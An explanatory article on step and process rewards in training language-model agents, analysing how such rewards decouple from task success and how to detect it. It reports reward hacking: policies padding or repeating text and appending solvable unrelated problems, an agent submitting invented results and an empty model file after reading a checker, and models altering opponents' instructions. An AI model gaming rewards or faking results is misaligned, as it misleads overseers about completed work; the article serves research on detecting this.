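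A gated reward, which counts step scores only when the task succeeds, can still be higher for a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose each success earns 1 plus the step score multiplied by a weight w. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time with perfect step scores of 1 earns 0.5 × (1 + w) on average, and one that succeeds 60% of the time with step scores of zero earns 0.6. The first policy therefore earns more when w exceeds 0.2. Training that moved an agent from the second policy to the first would count as decoupling, because the reward would rise while the success rate fell.

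The step reward's weight, w, limits how much success rate can be lost by maximizing the gated reward. A policy with success rate p earns at most p × (1 + w), and the most successful policy available, with rate p*, earns at least p*. The policy with the highest gated reward must therefore succeed at a rate of at least p*/(1 + w), which is 83% of p* when w is 0.2. If the same step reward is added without a gate, the lower bound is only p* − w, which guarantees nothing when p* is less than w.

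### Searching too much and too little

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before it decides. It gets a reward of 1 for the right verdict and another 0.5 for choosing the right search tool, but a gate withholds this bonus if the verdict is wrong.

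When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the model searched too little, wrote shorter responses, guessed from memory and became less accurate. When they rewarded tool use without the gate, it searched too much in both training and testing. They attribute the excess searching to rewarding the model for choosing the right tool even when its verdict was wrong.

The paper describes both effects in words and shows reward curves, but gives no accuracy figures for either. The ablation's only accuracy figures are 89.6% with a tool weight of 1 and 86.9% with a weight of 0.5, both with the gate in place, and the difference was not statistically significant. The version without the gate may also differ in other ways, because its stated reward range, from −0.5 to 1.5, implies a penalty for wrong tool choices that the gated formula does not contain.

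A model that guesses between two answers will also be right half the time. If it searches the right source, ignores the results and guesses, its average reward is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 if it guesses without searching. The gated reward therefore still encourages searching and ignoring the results, although using them earns a higher reward. At the 91.3% accuracy Hu and colleagues report in their main results, a model that always chose the right tool would average about 1.37. They do not claim to have eliminated reward hacking.

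### Grading the reasoning only among correct answers

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a method meant to make more use of a process reward than a simple gate does. A language model compares each mathematics solution with a reference solution and grades the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each solution gets a single grade, not one for each step.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on OlympiadBench. Training on the grade alone raised accuracy to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. Solutions then became much longer, and after training step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward approached 1. In one number theory problem, all three sampled solutions started sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors and gave its answer. The policy in ScalePRM had similarly learned to append a problem it could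 solve.

Multiplying the grade by the outcome prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was only 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for the outcome alone. PAPO reached 51.3%. It calculates two advantages for each attempt and adds them:

- The outcome advantage compares right and wrong answers across the whole group, as in GRPO.
- The process advantage compares the grades of the correct attempts with one another, and is zero for wrong attempts.

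Suppose a group contains two correct solutions graded 1, two correct solutions graded 0.5, and four wrong ones.

| Attempt | Advantage from the gated reward | Advantage from PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, graded 1 | +1.51 | +2 |
| Correct, graded 0.5 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1 |

Tan and colleagues argue that the difference between right and wrong answers hides differences in reasoning when there is a single normalisation. They also say the gated reward gives almost no signal when every answer is correct. But in that case the outcome advantage is zero and the gated reward equals the grade, so both methods calculate the same advantages. PAPO's improvement must therefore come from groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

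The separation can also give a correct solution a lower advantage than a wrong one. This cannot happen in a group of eight, the size Tan and colleagues used. But in a group of 16 with eleven correct solutions, ten graded 1 and one graded 0.5, the one graded 0.5 gets an advantage of about −2.49, while the wrong solutions get −1.48. Training would then discourage that correct solution more than the wrong ones.

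The content of the grades seems to matter. In a matched set of runs, PAPO finished at 49.7% and the outcome-only reward at 43.0%. Replacing the grades with random numbers gave 37.4%, and replacing them with solution length gave 40.5%. A run that compared lengths across all answers in the group, right and wrong, finished at 1.7%, which is good evidence for keeping wrong answers out of the comparison.

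PAPO's solutions also grew longer, but accuracy rose as they did. The grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 correct solutions. Those solutions came from the model before training, so the check doesn't measure whether the grades stayed accurate once the policy was trained to get high grades. Tan and colleagues have not tested PAPO on agents that use tools or work over many turns.

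### Step rewards that multiply into a chance of success

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) builds the outcome into the PRM itself. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define a "wrong state" as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state, given that no earlier step did. The probability of avoiding a wrong state through step t is

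S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

After the last step, T, this product estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The reward for each step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t)),

so the rewards add up to log S(T).

| Step | h(t) | S(t) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.92 |

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on CRM's rewards without checking its final answers during training. The model averaged 48.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE's minimum rule and 36.9% for an ordinary PRM. Adding a verifiable reward raised CRM's average only to 49.7%. Much of the lead over PURE comes from AIME 2024, where CRM solved 13 of 30 problems and PURE solved 8.

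The training curves give more direct evidence about hacking. With the ordinary PRM and another that learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policies filled their solutions with repeated text. In one example, the policy worked through an arithmetic sequence and then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over. With CRM, accuracy kept improving and the solutions did not fill with repeated text.

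Part of this protection may come from the sign of the rewards. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so repeating a step can't raise the total, although it can when a trainer sums positive scores.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, using log S(t) as the potential. But the trainer never returns the potential to zero, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Without a verifiable reward, the only training signal is the final potential, log S(T). CRM's safety therefore depends on how accurate S(T) is for the solutions the policy learns to write. A reply that stops after one harmless sentence could keep S close to 1, much like PURE's empty replies.

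Linking the step rewards to the outcome was not enough to make them accurate, either. CRM also trains on labels for the first wrong step, which come from *Math-Shepherd*. Without those labels, accuracy on MATH problems was 47.0% when choosing the best of 8 solutions and fell to 38.2% when choosing the best of 128. This drop suggests that the model was picking wrong solutions that it had scored too highly. With all the labels, the best of 128 reached 56.6%.

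### A PRM that keeps learning from outcomes

If a process reward model (PRM) stays fixed during training, the policy has time to find steps that the PRM scores wrongly. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) presents PRIME, a method that keeps retraining the PRM on the policy's latest attempts, using only whether each answer was right.

The PRM is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Its reward for a token is

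β × log(probability under the PRM / probability under a fixed reference model),

where β sets the scale. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole response, and a standard formula, the logistic function, converts that score into a predicted chance of being correct. A score of 2, for example, means 88%. If the answer turns out to be wrong, training lowers the score and with it the rewards for tokens in that response. The trainer calculates the returns from these token rewards and from the outcome separately, then adds them.

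Suppose the policy starts using a confident phrase that the PRM overrates. As the phrase appears in more wrong answers, the PRM learns from the outcome labels to stop rewarding it, whereas a fixed PRM would keep rewarding it. But PRIME doesn't gate token rewards on the final outcome, so a wrong answer can still earn them until the PRM has learned from enough similar failures.

PRIME learned from 2.5 times fewer samples than training with outcome rewards alone, and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%. Cui and colleagues found that the continual updates were key to its success. These results show that the rewards were useful, but CRM's curves of reward and accuracy measure robustness to hacking more directly.

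The labels also don't determine which tokens deserve credit. If a response should score 2, two key steps could get 1 each, or one could get 3 and the other −1. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of PRM, found that adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no improvement. But in a test by Zhang and colleagues, search guided by a fixed PRM of this kind reached 47.5% accuracy on MATH problems, compared with 63.0% for CRM and 58.0% for an ordinary PRM.

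*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that such rewards may generalise poorly to unfamiliar text because they rely on superficial cues. PRIME's updates should reduce this problem, since the PRM always trains on the policy's current output. The updates also require frequent outcome labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only when the outcome is a plain success or failure.

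### Good work in failures and useless work in successes

The main drawback of gating is that it discards good work in failed attempts. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

They also tested whether these openings were useful. On 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. However, each opening got 32 continuations, so a problem could receive up to 1,024 further attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 91% chance of failing 32 times in a row and a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The extra attempts could therefore explain some of the successes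 even if the openings did not help.

On hard problems, a gated reward often gives a model nothing to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model failed every sampled attempt on 41.7% of problems in MATH and 79.2% in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

VeriGate uses process reward model (PRM) scores only when every attempt in a group fails. When a group contains both successes and failures, it trains on the outcome alone. VeriGate reports that average accuracy improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model, with less reward hacking than when PRM scores replaced the outcome reward.

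But this uses the PRM where it is least reliable, since Agrawal and colleagues also found that its scores tracked correctness much less closely on harder problems. VeriGate then credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, which can reward padding. The earlier group had seven solutions with one error each and an eighth made of ten empty steps scored 0.9 each. The first empty step gets an advantage of about +3.2, while the first step of each of the other solutions gets about +0.8. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the summed rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, but this doesn't rule out the padding problem, because padding changes the rewards of only one solution.

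Gating also rewards useless steps in successful attempts, such as OpenReward's ignored search. ScalePRM's selective advantage avoids some of this by skipping steps that the PRM marks wrong in a successful solution, and PAPO can penalise a correct answer that has sloppy reasoning. Both methods depend on a grader that can recognise useless work.

### Credit up to the first error

VPPO (Liu et al., January 2026) gives partial reward to failed attempts. It treats the first step that a process reward model (PRM) scores below 0.8 as the first error. A correct solution earns 1, and a failed solution earns 0.5 at the end of the last step before the error. In a failed solution, training therefore credits only the tokens up to that point.

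Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail and the rewarded opening is 34% of each. The average credit per token is 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17. VPPO subtracts this average, so tokens in the openings get an advantage of +0.33 and later tokens get −0.17. GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero. If most attempts succeed, the average rises above 0.5 and even a good opening gets a negative advantage. VPPO raises such negative values to zero for the more capable starting model.

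The table compares VPPO with outcome-only GRPO and with an ungated reward that mixes the outcome with the average PRM score. It gives each method's average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Outcome only | Ungated mixture | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

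VPPO gained between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points, while the ungated mixture did worse than the outcome reward alone for every model. The effect of rewarding work in failed attempts therefore depends on how the trainer does it.

Part of the advantage is that the reward doesn't grow with the amount of work. If the expense agent got 0.5 for any failed attempt with a correct opening, the safe policy would get 0.5. The bold policy would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because it logs in correctly even when the upload later crashes. But if the crash came before any correct step, the bold policy would get only 0.1, and the safe policy, which never finishes, would again score higher.

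Rewarding failed attempts did allow one form of hacking to return. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole correct opening, the policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps. Suppose a large step contains three correct calculations and then a mistake. The PRM marks the entire step wrong, so none of it earns credit. If the policy writes each calculation as its own step, the first three join the correct opening. The solution still earns 0.5, but the reward moves to a later token, and training reinforces everything before it.

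To fix this, Liu and colleagues leave the last part of the opening unrewarded, a stretch with as many tokens as the problem statement. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy. The length is a rule of thumb, and they acknowledge that the method still depends on how the policy labels its steps. It also depends on the PRM, because a mistake that the PRM scores above 0.8 extends the rewarded opening.

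### When the outcome check is wrong

All these methods rely on some judgement of the final outcome, either during training or in the labels used to train the PRM. PURE does too, because it mixes PRM scores with verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems.

OpenReward assumes that a language model answers a question better with a source document than without one. It produced each pair of answers by asking the same question both ways, and labelled the answer written with the document as better. If that answer is sometimes worse, OpenReward sometimes rewards searches that led to the wrong verdict.

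A faulty check can do more harm in PRIME, because the PRM learns from it. If the checker accepts some kind of wrong answer, that answer earns the outcome reward and the PRM learns to reward the tokens before it, so retraining the PRM strengthens the exploit instead of removing it.

A faulty check can also undo the gate's protection against the safe policy. Suppose the expense checker wrongly accepts 20% of unfinished claims left on the last page, but never accepts a crashed session. The safe policy now passes 20% of the time without completing a claim, while the bold policy passes 10% of the time by completing one. With w at 0.3, the gated reward is 0.2 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.245 for the safe policy and 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 for the bold one. Even with w at zero, the safe policy gets twice as much reward.

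## Tests that show whether rewarded steps still lead to the outcome

Trainers need evidence other than the training reward to tell whether a policy's steps still lead to the outcome, because the reward also rises when the policy learns to exploit it. They can measure success separately during training, audit the grader beforehand, change a rewarded step to see whether the result changes, or put the agent in an environment with a known shortcut. Only measuring success separately can prove that the reward has decoupled from the outcome. The other tests can find a weak grader, a useless step or a tendency to take shortcuts, but these problems don't always cause decoupling.

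### Milestones reached and tasks finished

Suppose a trainer pays milestone rewards and measures the agent before and after training, on tasks it did not train on.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reach all milestones | 30% | 70% |
| Success among those attempts | 80% | 30% |
| Success overall | 24% | 21% |

The agent finishes fewer tasks than before, even though a chart of milestone rewards shows a large improvement because the share of attempts that reach every milestone more than doubles. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the number that reach every milestone and then fail rises from 60 to 490.

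The three-point fall in overall success is hard to detect. The trainer would need about 1,550 attempts before training and 1,550 after for it to reach two standard errors. For software agents that use 131,000 tokens per attempt, each set of 1,550 takes about 200 million tokens. The fall from 80% to 30% in success among attempts that reach the milestones is clear with 50 attempts before training and 50 after, of which about 15 and 35 reach the milestones.

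That fall is a warning but doesn't prove there is a problem. If half of the attempts that reached the milestones after training had succeeded, the rate would still have dropped from 80% to 50%, but overall success would have risen to 35%. This can happen when training helps weaker attempts get further before they fail. Trainers therefore have to judge the result by overall success. MiRA's developers compared subgoals with final results in a similar way, but a trainer who wants an early warning has to repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

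### Measurements during training

Çağatan and Zhao recorded a hidden reward alongside the observed one. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4 without any training on the task. A gap of that size in a trained model wouldn't show that the training caused it, so a trainer also needs a measurement from before training.

When trainers measure also matters. PURE's reward and accuracy curves separated only after 270 training steps, and one of PAPO's comparison runs lost nearly all its accuracy within 100 steps. A trainer who stops early or checks rarely could miss either failure. Trainers tend to keep whichever version of the policy scores best on the separate measure, as Uesato and colleagues did. That score is partly luck, so the final figure should come from tasks that weren't used to choose the version.

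Some warning signs are easy to record. Counting steps would have exposed the ScalePRM policy that split easy steps and the PURE policy that wrote everything as one step. Counting repeated text and attempts that end without an answer would catch several other exploits from earlier sections. But these counts can raise false alarms, since PAPO's solutions grew longer while their accuracy improved. They also miss exploits that change form, like the near-synonyms that got past PURE's check for repetition.

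Comparing the reward and success curves is most misleading when the success measure has the same fault as the reward. If both accept unfinished expense claims, for example, the curves rise together and the problem doesn't show.

### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers have studied the same pattern in *proxy* rewards, which are measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can optimise a proxy before performance on the real goal declines. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while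 the gold score rose and then fell.

They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how differently two policies behave.) For best-of-N selection,

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, so a trainer can't take a safe distance from one method and apply it to the other.

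The gold score can keep rising even as the gap between it and the proxy score grows. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that the proxy rates 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold score. Optimising the proxy widens the gap indefinitely, but the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the decline they saw must have some other cause. In training, it is normal for the outcome to improve more slowly than the step reward, but an outcome that stops improving or falls is a sign of decoupling.

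More data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement. If the data is the limit, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 25%. The formula fitted their results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. Both studies used reward models that score whole responses, so the constants may differ for a process reward model (PRM) that scores steps.

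### How a good proxy stops working

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by defining a reward as a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that a *base policy* produces, such as a typical human driver or a language model before reinforcement learning.

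Optimising the proxy can lead to behaviour that the base policy almost never produced, and for which the proxy no longer correlates with the outcome. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive normally. A policy trained to raise average speed made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

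Under their formal test, a policy is reward hacking if its true reward falls below the base policy's, whether or not the correlation disappears. All five of their examples meet this test.

| Task | Proxy | True reward, base policy | True reward, after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
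| Insulin dosing | Gives priority to cheaper treatment | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot responses | A smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards making plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The milestone example fits this account. Across individual attempts, the correlation between reaching all the milestones and succeeding falls from 0.86 before training to 0.34 afterwards. The success rate also falls below its starting level of 24%, so the example counts as reward hacking. If the rate had stayed at 24%, the example would still show decoupling but not reward hacking in this sense.

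Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the change in true reward:

change in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. χ² is another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does things that used to be rare. In the milestone example, χ² is about 3.3, mainly because attempts that reach every milestone and then fail rose from 6% to 49%. With that value, the formula allows success to fall by up to 3.0 percentage points despite the 40-point rise in milestones, and the actual fall was almost exactly that large.

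The same calculation suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. With a well-chosen penalty, the true reward rose above the base policy's in all five tasks. For agents on long tasks, the penalty should compare the situations that the trained policy and the base policy reach, rather than their individual actions. In the insulin task, a policy chose slightly smaller doses than the base policy, and the small differences added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range, though a comparison of individual actions would have found little wrong.

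### ProcessBench and PRMBench

An audit tests the grader on solutions with known faults before anyone uses it to train a policy. In mathematics, the standard audit is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. The grader must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a grader that approves everything scores zero.

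Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked each solution, and up to two more marked it if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. The remaining solutions may therefore under-represent the hardest cases, and Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels could still be wrong.

By these marks, 3.5% of the solutions with the right answer in GSM8K, the grade-school set, also contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% in Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A trainer who measures only final answers on hard problems can see success rise without knowing whether the written steps produced it.

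ProcessBench treats all errors alike. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert particular kinds of fault into correct solutions, including redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions and confident mistakes. Its 6,216 problems fall into nine categories. Volunteers checked a tenth of them and found more than 92% of the changes valid, so some steps labelled as faulty may not be. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 68.8 and humans scored 83.8.

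The open PRMs did worst on redundant steps, where they averaged 50.5, compared with 57.7 overall. The Qwen PRM that Tiwari and colleagues later used for training scored 78.5 on confident mistakes but only 49.0 on redundant steps. PURE's PRM scored 76.9 and 49.2. A redundant step isn't wrong, so a PRM that estimates correctness should accept it, and the low scores are a poor measure of how well these PRMs do that. The scores are still a useful warning about what a policy might learn, since policies trained on the Qwen and PURE PRMs learned to write steps that contributed nothing.

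### Consistency and causality

A grader can also give the right score for the wrong reason. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removed or replaced parts of the grader's input to find out which ones affect the score, then had the grader choose among several solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. The two Llama graders, an outcome reward model (ORM) and a PRM, chose among 8 from a 1-billion-parameter model.

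| What the grader saw | Skywork PRM | Llama ORM | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| (One solution, no grader) | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

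Xu and colleagues conclude that graders judge whether a solution is consistent, rather than whether its reasoning answers the question. The Skywork result supports this, since that grader lost only 0.4 points when the question was removed. But it had added only 2.1 points to begin with, so none of the changes could have lowered the score much. The Llama ORM lost 3.0 points without the question, as much as it lost without the first half of the steps.

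When given the wrong question, both Llama graders did worse than choosing a single solution without a grader, so they do use the question when they have one. Solutions often repeat the problem's numbers, which may be why the graders still work partly without the question. The test also can't distinguish a grader that follows an argument from one that recognises familiar patterns, because both would detect a mismatched question.

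If a grader mostly checks consistency, a policy could earn reward with a coherent solution to a different problem. Policies in ScalePRM and in PAPO's comparison run earned reward this way, but their graders were different, so the study doesn't explain those failures.

### Why a good audit score doesn't predict training

A PRM with a higher audit score can be no safer to train against, and two PRMs discussed earlier are the clearest example. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5 and the small Skywork PRM scored 36.4, but the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on the Qwen PRM ended with zero accuracy.

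Audits use solutions from ordinary models, whereas training searches for solutions that the grader overrates. Shihab and Afrin point out that tests of locating errors and of ranking good solutions above bad ones don't measure how a fixed PRM behaves when someone optimises against its score. A flaw as rare as the earlier one-in-a-million example is very unlikely to appear among ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions.

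An audit's design can also exclude the exploits it needs to test for. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the ProcessBench solutions into steps of a more uniform size before annotators marked them. This made the marking more consistent but removed the tiny and giant steps that policies have used to exploit PRMs. Zheng and colleagues also had no reason to include a reply that makes one harmless remark and stops.

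Harder audits can cover some of these cases. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public PRMs on 4,687 solutions, using changes that should not affect the correct label. The Qwen PRM was most sensitive to added steps, while Skywork and Math-Shepherd were most sensitive to changes of position. The most accurate PRM on ordinary solutions could be less robust to these changes. An audit like this only tests the changes its designers think of, and a policy may find others.

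Ordinary accuracy is still useful. In their experiments with proxies, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on unseen comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, even if they differed in size and data. An audit also takes far less compute than a training run once the labels exist. A low score is a good reason to reject a grader, but success still has to be measured during training even if the grader scores well.

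### Changing a step and rerunning the attempt

Suppose the expense agent earns a reward for looking up an exchange rate. A tester can check whether the agent uses the rate by changing the returned value from 1.10 to 1.30 and letting the agent continue. If it enters the same amount as before, it probably ignored the rate, a problem that *Proof-of-Use* addresses.

A step's effect on the outcome is the success rate with the step intact minus the success rate with it removed or corrupted. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed with a lookup's real result and 58 of 100 succeed with the result blanked out, the measured effect is two percentage points. The standard error is about seven points, so the lookup might help a little or even do harm.

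An unchanged result can be a false alarm. The agent may notice that 1.30 is implausible and look the rate up again, which means it used the step more carefully than the unchanged result suggests. It may also reach the same result another way after the tester removes a useful step. The opposite error occurs when the edit confuses the agent and the attempt fails even though the step was useless. As a control, the tester can make an equally large edit that keeps the content the same. Tiwari and colleagues did this in their rephrasing test, which changed the wording of solutions but kept the mathematics.

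A tester can also change the task's input instead of a step. In the MONA loan experiment, changing only the applicant's nationality showed that the ordinary model still used nationality, although its summaries never mentioned it. The researchers knew which fact to change, but this kind of test misses any influence that nobody thinks to vary.

Testing every step of a forty-step attempt takes 640 partial reruns if the tester compares two versions of each step and reruns each version eight times. On real websites, the tester also has to restore the site to its state at that step before each rerun.

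### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

The same method can test a model's written reasoning. In the solution to the face-mask problem, Tyrion's six masks a day are doubled to get 12. A tester can change the six to an eight and let the model finish. A model that relies on its written steps should answer 16. If it still answers 12, it either corrected the error or got the answer in some other way, such as from memory. A tester can also cut the reasoning short. If the model gives the same answer after only the first line, the remaining lines probably weren't needed.

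Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a note that the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, its reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic finding that models' reasoning can omit their reliance on hints.

Thaman's own results come from agents that took shortcuts on computer tasks. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of the episodes with an exploit included an explicit justification for it. One model planned to invent plausible test results because of "time constraints". A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. Thaman did not edit the reasoning, so we can't tell from the 72% whether the stated justifications caused the exploits.

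Grading a policy's visible reasoning during training can make that reasoning less informative, because the policy can learn to write what the grader approves of while reaching its answers in another way.

### Environments with known shortcuts

Testers can also watch for shortcuts directly. Thaman's benchmark gives agents long computer tasks, such as searching logs or training a small prediction model, in a workspace where they can cheat. A grader outside the workspace recomputes the results on hidden data, and a separate set of rules scans the agent's commands for six kinds of exploit. Because the two checks are separate, a run can count as both correct and an exploit.

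One task required an agent to prepare data, choose features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, which never opened the trained model, and then submitted invented results and an empty model file. The submission passed every visible check. Skipping or faking required steps was the most common kind of exploit, at 31% of the total.

Across 13 models from 2025 and earlier, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and original training data but not its reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Rates rose sharply when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check.

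A rate of zero can be misleading. On harder versions of the tasks that kept the same shortcuts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 1.8% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. Sonnet's increase is too small to be reliable on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks.

Thaman also checked the detection rules by hand. Of 50 flagged runs, three were false alarms in which the agent had listed a directory without using what it found. None of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which would almost double the benchmark's average exploit rate of 6.5%. Larger samples are expensive because each episode costs $5 to $50 in model use.

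Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text games so that their use would be easier to detect. They added a file system to the games, and in some, a hidden file contains the solution. In others, the game's code has a deliberate bug, such as one that lets the agent put a large disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi. Two-player games let the agent read or alter its opponent's instructions. A program records when the agent uses one of these shortcuts, so no human or language model has to judge the behaviour.

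The 12 models they compared had an average hack rate of 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A trial was three games in a row, and it counted as a hack if the model hacked in any of them. Each model's rate is the average over four kinds of shortcut. Models exploited the planted bugs in 34.8% of trials but altered an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. Models hacked more often in harder games, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate but not to zero.

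Some of these hacks may be innocent. The game prompts don't prohibit reading other files, and the program flags an agent as soon as it opens the solution file, whatever it does next. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. They consider deliberate exploitation more likely in general, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and models that hacked once almost always did so again. Most of the work in this test is design, since someone has to write a suitable bug for each game.

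Neither benchmark shows whether step rewards cause this behaviour, because neither involved training an agent on them. R1-Zero, which had the highest rate in Thaman's tests, was trained with rule-based rewards for its answers and format, not for each reasoning step. Most of the planted shortcuts also lead directly to the final result, so an agent that takes one can appear to succeed, unlike a decoupled agent.

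A closer test is to plant a shortcut to a milestone. For example, the expense website could have a button that marks the expenses as entered while the form is still empty. A trainer could train two copies of the same agent, one with milestone rewards and one with only the outcome reward, and compare how often each presses the button and how often each completes a claim. If only the first copy learned to press the button, and it completed no more claims than before, the milestone reward would be the likely cause. The test would require two full training runs and would detect only planted shortcuts.
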